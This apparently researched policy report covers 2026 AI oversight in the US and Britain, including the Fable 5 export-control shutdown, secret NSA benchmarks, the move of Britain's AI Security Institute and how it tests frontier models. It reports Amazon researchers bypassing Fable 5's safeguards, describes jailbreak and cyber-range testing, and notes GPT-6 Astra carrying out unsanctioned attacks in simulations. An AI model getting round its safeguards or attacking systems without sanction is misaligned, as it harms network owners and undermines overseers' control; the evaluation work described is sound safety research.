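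Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) took this as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But it noted that the same section created the measuring tool that a mandatory system would need.

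### The order to shut off Fable 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power and forced a frontier model off the market. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

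Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that officials had begged the company for hours to work with them first. The government never publicly disclosed a specific threat.

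Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers had to guess what might provoke a similar order.

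One part of the Commerce Department had a voluntary testing agreement with Anthropic, and another part shut off the company's product. The NSA did not issue the order, although it had new authority over designations.

### Is it licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government now effectively licenses frontier models. He believes that a series of steps together created this system, though no single step did. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it. The export controls on Anthropic then showed every other developer what might happen if it refused a request.

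His best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. It said the government had asked for the limited preview, and that OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

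Conner partly fears favouritism. An administration that chooses trusted partners in secret could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's product while a rival's goes on sale. He presents both cases as hypothetical and has no evidence that either has happened. He also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

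The order's wording does not support the strongest version of his claim. Developers choose whether to enter the framework and face no penalty for staying out. The government gets access to a covered model for up to 30 days, but Section 3 gives it no right to block the model's release afterwards. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have gone further without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried.

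But the denial in Section 3(c) protects developers less than it seems to, because it applies only to that section. Another clause leaves intact every power agencies already have under other laws, including the one the Commerce Department used on 12 June. Under a further clause, standard in executive orders, nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. If officials began to treat the voluntary framework as compulsory, a developer would need to sue under some other law.

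Conner is therefore right about how the government behaved in June and July 2026, when one leading developer withdrew its models under orders and another delayed a launch on request. Ball, who worked for the Trump administration and shares little of Conner's politics, reached the same view in June. The conclusion still rests on two cases a few weeks apart. "Licensing" may also be too generous a word, since an applicant for a licence normally knows the requirements. Ball thought nobody knew them in this case, including the officials making the decisions, and he expected those officials to keep refusing broad releases until someone wrote a standard.

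The framework might have resolved that complaint, but the White House said it would keep the document secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August, and it was still unpublished on 13 October. That day, in *The Many Open Questions* on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain's testers.

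### OSTP and the meaning of "super intelligence"

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across federal agencies. It does not test models or regulate companies. Its director is usually also the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, the title Trump's AI orders use for the science adviser.

That adviser had a leading role at the start of Trump's second term, when the January 2025 order reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* made the science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser responsible for writing the AI Action Plan. Under Executive Order 14409, the security agencies consult the science adviser about the benchmark and the NSA director consults the adviser about each designation, but the adviser has no decision-making power.

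Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September 2026. According to *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), from the personal newsletter The White Rabbit Report, the order directs the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and gives OSTP the job of proposing a legal definition of the new term. Until one exists, the term has the meaning that Congress gave to "artificial intelligence" in an earlier statute.

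That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which would include an email spam filter. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system that greatly outperforms humans at almost everything, and no such system was in use when Trump signed the order. If Congress later attaches duties or exemptions to "super intelligence", OSTP's wording could determine whether they apply to a handful of frontier developers or to most of the software industry.

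### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, days after leading companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

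Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* gives the backgrounds of all four leaders, who all went to law school. Clayton, who became intelligence director only in August 2026, is a corporate lawyer who has also been a federal prosecutor and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Michael was Uber's chief business officer, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They know how to run agencies and companies, but none has worked as an AI researcher.

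The wider membership is very senior. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice-President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and two participants from outside government, Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks. Rice is a former secretary of state. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's first AI "czar" and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers.

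The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the count began with the announcement, the report would be due around the beginning of February 2027. Under its charter, the force is to review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. The White Rabbit Report says Politico's copy of the charter also lists civil liberties, standards for models and excessive regulation as subjects. Officials told the Journal that industry would still have the main role in managing risks.

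The force may not be temporary, because its charter allows for an extension or for the transfer of its functions to a government agency. The report could therefore settle whether a science agency or a security agency does the work in future. Other departments are already organising around the force. In November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will coordinate AI-related prosecutions and civil cases and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

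### What the security agencies add, and what is lost

The NSA has hacking expertise that NIST lacks. Its staff break into foreign systems, so they can judge whether an attack devised by a model is new or a refinement of one criminals already use. They also have secret knowledge of which American networks are weak, and can assess a model's abilities against those weaknesses. Civilian testers without that knowledge could badly underestimate the danger of a model, or raise an alarm about one that gives attackers nothing new.

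Security agencies can also act on what they find. Executive Order 14409 told CISA to issue binding instructions on protecting civilian federal networks, and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share newly discovered software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. A worrying test result could therefore lead to a repair before the model reaches the public. Officials in Washington are also unlikely to forget to inform the NSA, whereas Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the Medicare breach days after the intelligence agency did.

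The main drawback is that outsiders lose the chance to catch mistakes. The NSA helps set the threshold, and its director then decides which models cross it. Developers cannot see what the benchmark measures or check that officials apply it equally to their rivals, and academics cannot repeat the tests. The public would have trouble detecting whether the threshold was too low, which would delay harmless models, or too high, which would allow dangerous ones to be released without a review.

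NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not oblige anyone to publish test results either. But NIST routinely published its methods and asked for comments on them, which might in time have led to public standards for frontier models.

Some of the secrecy looks unnecessary. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, pointed out that export-control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of a processor. Companies therefore know their obligations, while the government's assessment methods stay classified. A public threshold for hacking ability would be harder to write than one for key length, because it depends on which tasks a tester chooses. But officials could publish a rough screen, based on computing power or a set of open tests, and keep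 the detailed benchmark secret.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. A model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities endangers American hospitals and banks, but it is also useful to an agency that spies on foreign networks. The NSA might want to keep such a model from the public for both reasons, and outsiders would not know which one had mattered more. The South Korean science ministry has a similar conflict between enforcing the rules and promoting economic growth.

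The narrow scope of the reviews under the June order may be a bigger problem than the secrecy. The reviews do not cover biological risks, which are part of CAISI's remit. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI and making it the government's main evaluator of frontier models, with the added task of measuring whether AI systems are improving themselves. Developers have an obvious interest in being examined by an agency that cannot punish them, but someone in government still has to examine the dangers unrelated to hacking.

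### Proposals to open up the process

On 9 October 2026, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu set out two changes to the June order. Both would leave the final decision with the NSA director.

The first would separate the people who test a model from the people who set the threshold. The Defense Department would pay research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute to run the classified benchmark. These centres are non-profit or university bodies with secure buildings and security-cleared staff. They work for the government under long-term contracts that limit what they can earn elsewhere. For each standard, the centre would report whether the model exceeds the threshold or the result is undetermined, and would include its methods and the limits of its tests. The full proposal,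 also printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), suggests planning for $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million in each later year.

Liu's model is FedRAMP, the federal government's programme for approving cloud-computing services. Independent assessors examine a service and write a report, and a federal official decides whether to accept the risk. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the proposed centres, while not dependent on AI companies for money, would depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Their reports would also be classified, so although a second team of experts might well catch a technical error, the public would have to take the result on trust.

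Liu's second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners" after inviting public comment. Early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage, and without criteria it may go to firms that already know the right officials. CISA had this problem with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, an industry partnership it founded in 2021. Most of the first members were large technology and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join. Rural hospitals and small water utilities need early warning more than Amazon does, but they are less likely to be invited. NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the classified benchmark.

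## Why did Britain abolish its science department, and what happened to AI safety?

Britain also moved its AI testers closer to the centre of government in the summer of 2026, as part of a wider reorganisation meant to promote economic growth rather than in response to an alarming model. On 20 July, his first day as prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The AI Security Institute (AISI) went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. Two other ministries took most of the rest of DSIT's work.

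### What DSIT held together

By 2026, DSIT was responsible for research funding, AI policy, AISI, the government's digital services, and policy on telecoms and online safety. The digital services joined in 2024, when Peter Kyle brought in the Government Digital Service and two related teams from the Cabinet Office. One of these teams, the Incubator for AI, develops AI tools for government. According to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*, ministers wanted the rest of government to adopt technology faster and the tech industry to have a single voice in government.

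Some problems are easier to handle when one department has all these functions. If AISI had found that a new model was unusually good at breaking into software, the same secretary of state would have been responsible for the testers and for the team that runs GOV.UK, the government's main website. Dunlop, of the Institute for Government, argued more broadly that DSIT could consider AI alongside other new technologies, computing infrastructure and the government's own digital strategy. Companies liked the arrangement too. Two trade bodies, techUK and the Startup Coalition, called DSIT "a single front door" in a letter to Burnham quoted in Electronic Specifier's *Andy Burnham scraps DSIT in department shakeup*.

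Dunlop accepts that DSIT struggled at first to influence the rest of government, and that the 2024 transfer made it harder to fill senior posts. Before the abolition, a Labour source told the Financial Times that the department had "not been firing on all cylinders".

### Where the pieces went

A British prime minister can abolish a department without Parliament's prior approval. The government usually has to lay an order before Parliament to transfer functions between ministers, but the order generally stands unless MPs object, as the Institute for Government's *Machinery of government changes* explains. Burnham could therefore move AISI almost as easily as Rishi Sunak had created it.

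The main changes appear in a fact sheet published on 22 July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026):

| DSIT function | Home since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI strategy and AI adoption in the public sector | Cabinet Office |
| AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |
| Science, innovation and research funding | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) |
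| Government Digital Service, including the Incubator for AI | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
| Online safety and telecoms | DCMS |

DBIST is the former business and trade department, renamed and given a larger remit. Its secretary of state, Jonathan Reynolds, is now responsible for UK Research and Innovation as well as trade policy and support for industry. According to Raconteur, DBIST and the Cabinet Office jointly govern the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies.

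The division is awkward in places. The Cabinet Office is in charge of getting civil servants to use AI, but the Incubator for AI, which builds tools for them, went to DCMS.

### The Taskforce, the adviser and the minister

Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. The new office's AI Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy. The press release that launched the Taskforce on 24 July, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, gives it the job of transforming public services and promoting growth. It compares the Taskforce to the Vaccines Taskforce, which Sunak's government also cited in 2023 as the model for the body that became AISI. The release's only sentence on AISI gives its new home but no new safety task.

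Three people lead the Taskforce in different roles. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it politically. Patrick Vallance, who had resigned as science minister four days earlier for personal reasons, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. Ollie Ilott is the senior official in charge, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Ilott already knew AISI well, having been a founding director and having been responsible for it as DSIT's interim director general for AI.

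Narayan, previously a junior minister in DSIT, now attends cabinet and holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and DBIST. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* presents this as a promotion for AI, and it plainly was one for Narayan. But Burnham also cut the post of technology secretary. Until July, the technology secretary sat in cabinet and ran a whole department for science and technology, whereas Narayan shares two departments with other ministers.

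The prime minister's AI adviser, Jade Leung, was supposed to support the Taskforce. She was also AISI's chief technology officer and had held both jobs since August 2025, when Keir Starmer was prime minister. At the end of September 2026 she gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course" in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

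### The government's reasons

One of ministers' main reasons for the reorganisation was that technology belongs within economic policy. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, told the House of Lords on 21 July that the government should not treat science and technology as "an isolated issue". Reynolds argued on the radio that combining research with business and trade would help British companies make money from British inventions. A bigger department might also win more arguments with the Treasury about research budgets.

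The second reason was that AI affects every department and so needs direction from the centre. There is some historical support for this in *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach*, a Civil Service World article by Patrick Diamond, a former head of policy planning in Downing Street, and Vijay Luthra, a former civil servant. They wrote that the Department for Exiting the European Union, created in 2016, struggled because an ordinary department cannot direct others of equal rank.

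These are reasonable arguments, but they support different arrangements. If AI is mainly an economic matter, it belongs in DBIST, but if it needs central direction, breaking up digital government and sending part of it to the culture ministry is hard to explain. Neither argument is really about testing models. To justify moving AISI, ministers needed to show that a cabinet secretary or prime minister could do something with its findings that a science secretary could not. They could perhaps have shown this, since the centre of government can tell the health department to fix a hospital system, but they mostly talked about growth.

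There may also have been a bureaucratic motive. City AM, citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that the idea began inside the Cabinet Office. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the newspaper that central officials had always resented losing their digital teams in 2024. However, the Cabinet Office did not get the Government Digital Service back, which weakens this explanation.

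### The objections

Dunlop called the reorganisation a mistake. She thought Burnham should have given DSIT more backing if he doubted its effectiveness, since it had just recovered from one upheaval and would now begin another. She also doubted that the centre of government would be better at getting the public sector to use AI. The Government Digital Service had previously been in the Cabinet Office, where it had struggled to change how other departments worked.

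Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Starmer on AI, was mostly worried about timing. In a post quoted in ITPro's *UK tech trade associations hit out amidst reports DSIT could be scrapped*, he argued that a reorganisation would take up senior science and technology officials' time at a critical moment. Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition said it would probably waste six months. According to Raconteur, Ian Hogarth, who still chaired AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. His warning deserves attention because he built the institute by persuading researchers to leave well-paid jobs. AISI cannot match those salaries, so it depends more than most public bodies on its staff believing the work is worthwhile and will continue.

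Not everyone in the industry objected. Tim Flagg of UKAI, another trade association, thought a move to the Cabinet Office might show greater ambition for AI. But he agreed with Clifford about the danger of distraction and delay.

### What reorganisations cost

The best-known estimate is that a new department costs at least £15 million, which covers things like offices, computer systems and branding. It comes from White and Dunleavy's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments*, a 2010 joint project of the Institute for Government and the London School of Economics. They relied heavily on interviews with senior civil servants who had been through mergers and demergers over the previous 30 years, because the government kept little information about the costs.

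In 2019 the Institute for Government added an estimate of lost productivity. It assumed that a fifth of the staff in a reorganised department would be 20% less productive for ten months (Johnstone, 2019, *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*). That amounts to about 3.3% of a year's staff costs, or £34 million for the business department that Theresa May created in 2016. Johnstone's headline gives the productivity loss as £19 million, apparently by treating the £34 million as a total and subtracting the £15 million set-up cost. But the Institute's *Creating and dismantling government departments* describes the £34 million as a further cost on top of the £15 million. The percentages are assumptions, which the Institute considered conservative, so the result is only a rough guide.

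Aligning staff pay can cost far more than either. Creating the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001 cost about £173 million, of which £140 million went on bringing two groups of staff onto the same pay. The Institute thought Sunak's 2023 overhaul, which created DSIT and two other departments, could cost more than £100 million, according to The Independent.

None of these figures measures what Burnham's changes cost, and they are even less useful for AISI on its own. If the Institute's formula applied to AISI's technical staff of just over 100, the loss would equal three or four people's work for a year. That may be bearable, especially as AISI moved as a single unit while DSIT's other officials were divided among three departments. But an average is a poor guide to the effect on a small group of specialists. If the two people who best understand how to test a model for biological risks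 resign, AISI may have to postpone that work until it can replace them.

The 2020 merger of the Foreign Office and the international development department gives some support to Hogarth's fear. Diamond and Luthra report that turnover nearly doubled among the merged department's Grade 6 officials, who are fairly senior managers. The merger also cost at least £24.7 million.

### What happened in the first months

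There are no published figures on departures from AISI since the move, so nobody outside government can yet say whether Hogarth was right. Leung's change of role isn't good evidence that he was, because she gave personal reasons and stayed involved part-time, and Narayan's public thanks contained no hint of a dispute.

The abolition was followed immediately by some delay. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) noted that on 21 July, the day after the abolition, it was unclear which department would house the Government Digital Service. The fact sheet settled this the next day. Ilott was appointed on 10 August, three weeks after Burnham took office. DSIT was also partway through major reforms to research funding, and Johnson predicted "policy flux" in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026).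 These delays affected AISI only indirectly, if at all. Hallas's six months would not end until January 2027.

AISI did stop testing for a time, because the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from new frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 12 October Narayan announced in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reorganisation did not cause the gap, though it is hard to know whether a settled department would have negotiated a quicker end to it.

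The same speech contained the new structure's first large package of AI security measures, and the work was spread widely:

- Narayan, the cyber minister at DCMS and the security minister would lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems.
- DCMS, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, would work out how to contain incidents caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.
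- Dan Jarvis, the security minister, would lead a cross-government programme on cyber-attacks, including those that use AI.

Narayan also promised amendments to an already planned cyber security bill. The first measure built on existing work. Officials had used frontier AI in a series of internal events to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which they then fixed. A central monitoring service had also helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

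Dunlop's concern about scattered responsibilities fits this package quite well. Before July, AISI and the Government Digital Service had the same secretary of state, who could have settled a disagreement between them over how to protect a government website. They now answer to different ministers. But DSIT could not have delivered the whole package alone. It never controlled the National Cyber Security Centre or the security minister, and an attack on a hospital or a tax system would always have involved other departments. The ministers agreed a joint plan within three months of the abolition, which counts slightly against the most pessimistic forecasts. Many details were still undecided when Narayan spoke, so carrying out the plan will be a harder test of the new structure.

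### Who scrutinises AISI now?

In the House of Commons, a committee of MPs normally examines the work of each government department. Until July 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, examined DSIT, including AISI. When Kyle renamed the institute in 2025, he wrote to Onwurah to explain why.

If MPs follow the usual pattern, the business committee will examine research funding, and the culture committee will examine digital services and online safety. AISI and AI strategy would go to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, which covers the Cabinet Office. That committee also scrutinises the civil service and the constitution, and its members did not join it to scrutinise model evaluations.

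It is not clear how far MPs have adopted this division. In early September Onwurah still chaired the science committee and was raising concerns about a conflict of interest. Clifford had accepted a job at Anthropic while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, and resigned from the agency on 7 September, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Onwurah had also warned in August that the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026). The same worry applies to the committees, since an inquiry into the October package could involve three or four of them, none of which would examine all of it.

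### A science department or the centre?

A technical institute benefits from being in a science department. The department's minister spends most of the week on science and technology, its officials know how to fund research and hire scientists, and the companies the institute tests already deal with those officials. The institute is also at some distance from the prime minister's political staff, which could help if a test result embarrassed the government. But the department lacks authority over the rest of Whitehall. If a model can attack the benefits system, the science secretary can only ask the minister in charge of benefits to act.

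The centre has that authority, and a warning from AISI now passes through fewer officials before it reaches the prime minister. In late November AISI briefed Burnham on AI systems that might soon improve themselves. He asked it to publish its letter to him and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Supporters of the move would have hoped for roughly this response.

AISI already had a route to the prime minister before the reorganisation. Hogarth reported to both Sunak and the technology secretary in 2023. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, Leung reported directly to both Starmer and the science secretary from August 2025. AISI's four months in the prime minister's office did not make AI a priority for Andy Burnham either. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the Financial Times's judgement that AI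 had seemed a "largely peripheral" issue when he took office. Tom Ough, writing for UnHerd, credited Burnham's change of mind to AISI's letter and a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. A prime minister who took such an attack seriously would probably have asked to see AISI's scientists wherever they worked.

An institute at the centre of government also depends more on the prime minister's interest. If a future prime minister cared little about AI, AISI could be close to power but have nobody there with time to read its reports. In a science department, at least one cabinet minister would have to take an interest in it as part of the job.

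A few months of evidence is not enough to decide between the two. AI became more alarming during the same months, so ministers would have paid it more attention under any structure, and the American block on testing makes AISI's late-summer output a poor measure of the effect of any change in Whitehall. New structures also take time to work properly. A senior official who helped create the 2016 business department said it needed about two years to operate as a single organisation. White and Dunleavy recommended that governments assess every such change within 18 months, which here would mean by January 2028.

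## How can a government institute test models it has no legal right to see?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gained no new powers when it moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, and still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. In July 2025 an MP asked Kyle, then the technology secretary, whether he planned to give AISI statutory powers. His junior minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point where people use them.

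By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier AI systems. It needs no permission to test open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable models on their own servers, so AISI relies on voluntary agreements to see those before release.

### What developers hand over

AISI deals with each developer separately. According to Anthropic, its work with AISI began as consultations and later included access to models at various stages of development. AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience.

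Developers often give AISI access that their customers never get. Commercial models usually come with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Testers need these filters off to find out whether a model can plan a cyber-attack, because otherwise the test may only show that the filters work. The filters stay on when testers check whether criminals could get past them, and inside knowledge helps testers find weaknesses faster. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and a view of its internal safety monitoring, according to LLMBase's summary of the company's account.

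The time available for testing can be very short. AISI ran its hardest cyber test on an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model mid-month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Four days is enough to run an existing test, but this one had taken five months to build. AISI therefore has to guess what the next models will be able to do and build tests for them before any developer offers access.

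Testing models takes permanent staff and a lot of computing power. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 researchers in May 2024. It also lists more than £15 million in grants for outside research, and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. The £1.5 billion is the value of the national facilities, not extra funding for AISI.

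### What AISI tests

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes the institute's main methods. AISI tests models in chemistry and biology with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. It compares the models' scores with those of people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

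AISI also asks models to write step-by-step protocols for experiments, because laboratory work takes more than answering questions. It marks each protocol out of ten, and a mark below five means an essential part is missing. Scientists then tried a selection of the protocols in a real laboratory to check the marks. AISI also runs "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it, for example by comparing novices who use a model with novices who have only the internet.

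The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Harder ones use a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must carry out a long series of steps across many machines. To test safeguards, specialists try to jailbreak a model (trick it into answering requests it should refuse) and record how much effort that takes. Tests of autonomy include simplified versions of AI research and of a model copying itself to other computers.

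AISI usually runs each task ten times because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The score also depends on how many tokens (fragments of text) AISI lets the model read and write, and a low limit can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do, which matters when ministers use a low score to reassure people.

### What happens to the results

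AISI privately reports the weaknesses it finds to the developer. According to LLMBase, it sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports between May and August 2025, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, stricter policy enforcement and further classifier training. OpenAI says part of this work concerned safeguards against biological misuse. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that British and American testers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The evidence comes largely from the companies, which benefit from looking cooperative, but they have little reason to invent flaws in their own products.

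AISI publishes only part of what it learns. It releases separate evaluations with scores for some models, while the Trends Report combines results and does not rank developers. AISI keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outside scientists cannot repeat those tests.

Both sides gain from the arrangement. Developers get help from experts in intelligence analysis and national security, whose knowledge few companies have, and can fix flaws before criminals find them. The government gets early warning of new capabilities and sees how the companies work. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is meant both to inform governments and to strengthen the companies' systems.

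AISI cannot demand a model by a certain date or make a developer fix a flaw, and because it needs developers' permission to test, it could be reluctant to publish embarrassing results. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, and OpenAI still gave AISI the model's successor to test six weeks later. That is encouraging, but outsiders cannot know whether AISI has withheld other embarrassing findings.

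### One model from access to publication

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to the model before its release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the institute began with capture-the-flag challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

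AISI then tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

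Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that the test did not show how the model would handle the industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers.

The Last Ones had no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

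The following week, ministers cited the result in an open letter to business leaders, writing that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had previously assessed. They presented the finding as a warning to potential victims. AISI similarly advised them to install security updates, control who has access and keep proper logs.

The tests quickly became too easy. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges when AISI tested it in May. In response, AISI built Zero Energy, a range with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. It published the first results on 1 December.

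| Results published in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
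| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an infrastructure fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had not expected any public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026, but the first models to solve it did so at first use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The time of just over five hours given in some coverage was for its fastest run.

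AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, with good reason, since better tools, more money or a human guide could all help a model. But a misconfigured router made the range easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach internal servers from the start, although they still had no passwords. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and switched off one of Windows' main password protections, and nobody was defending the network. The next version of Zero Energy should show how much the router mattered.

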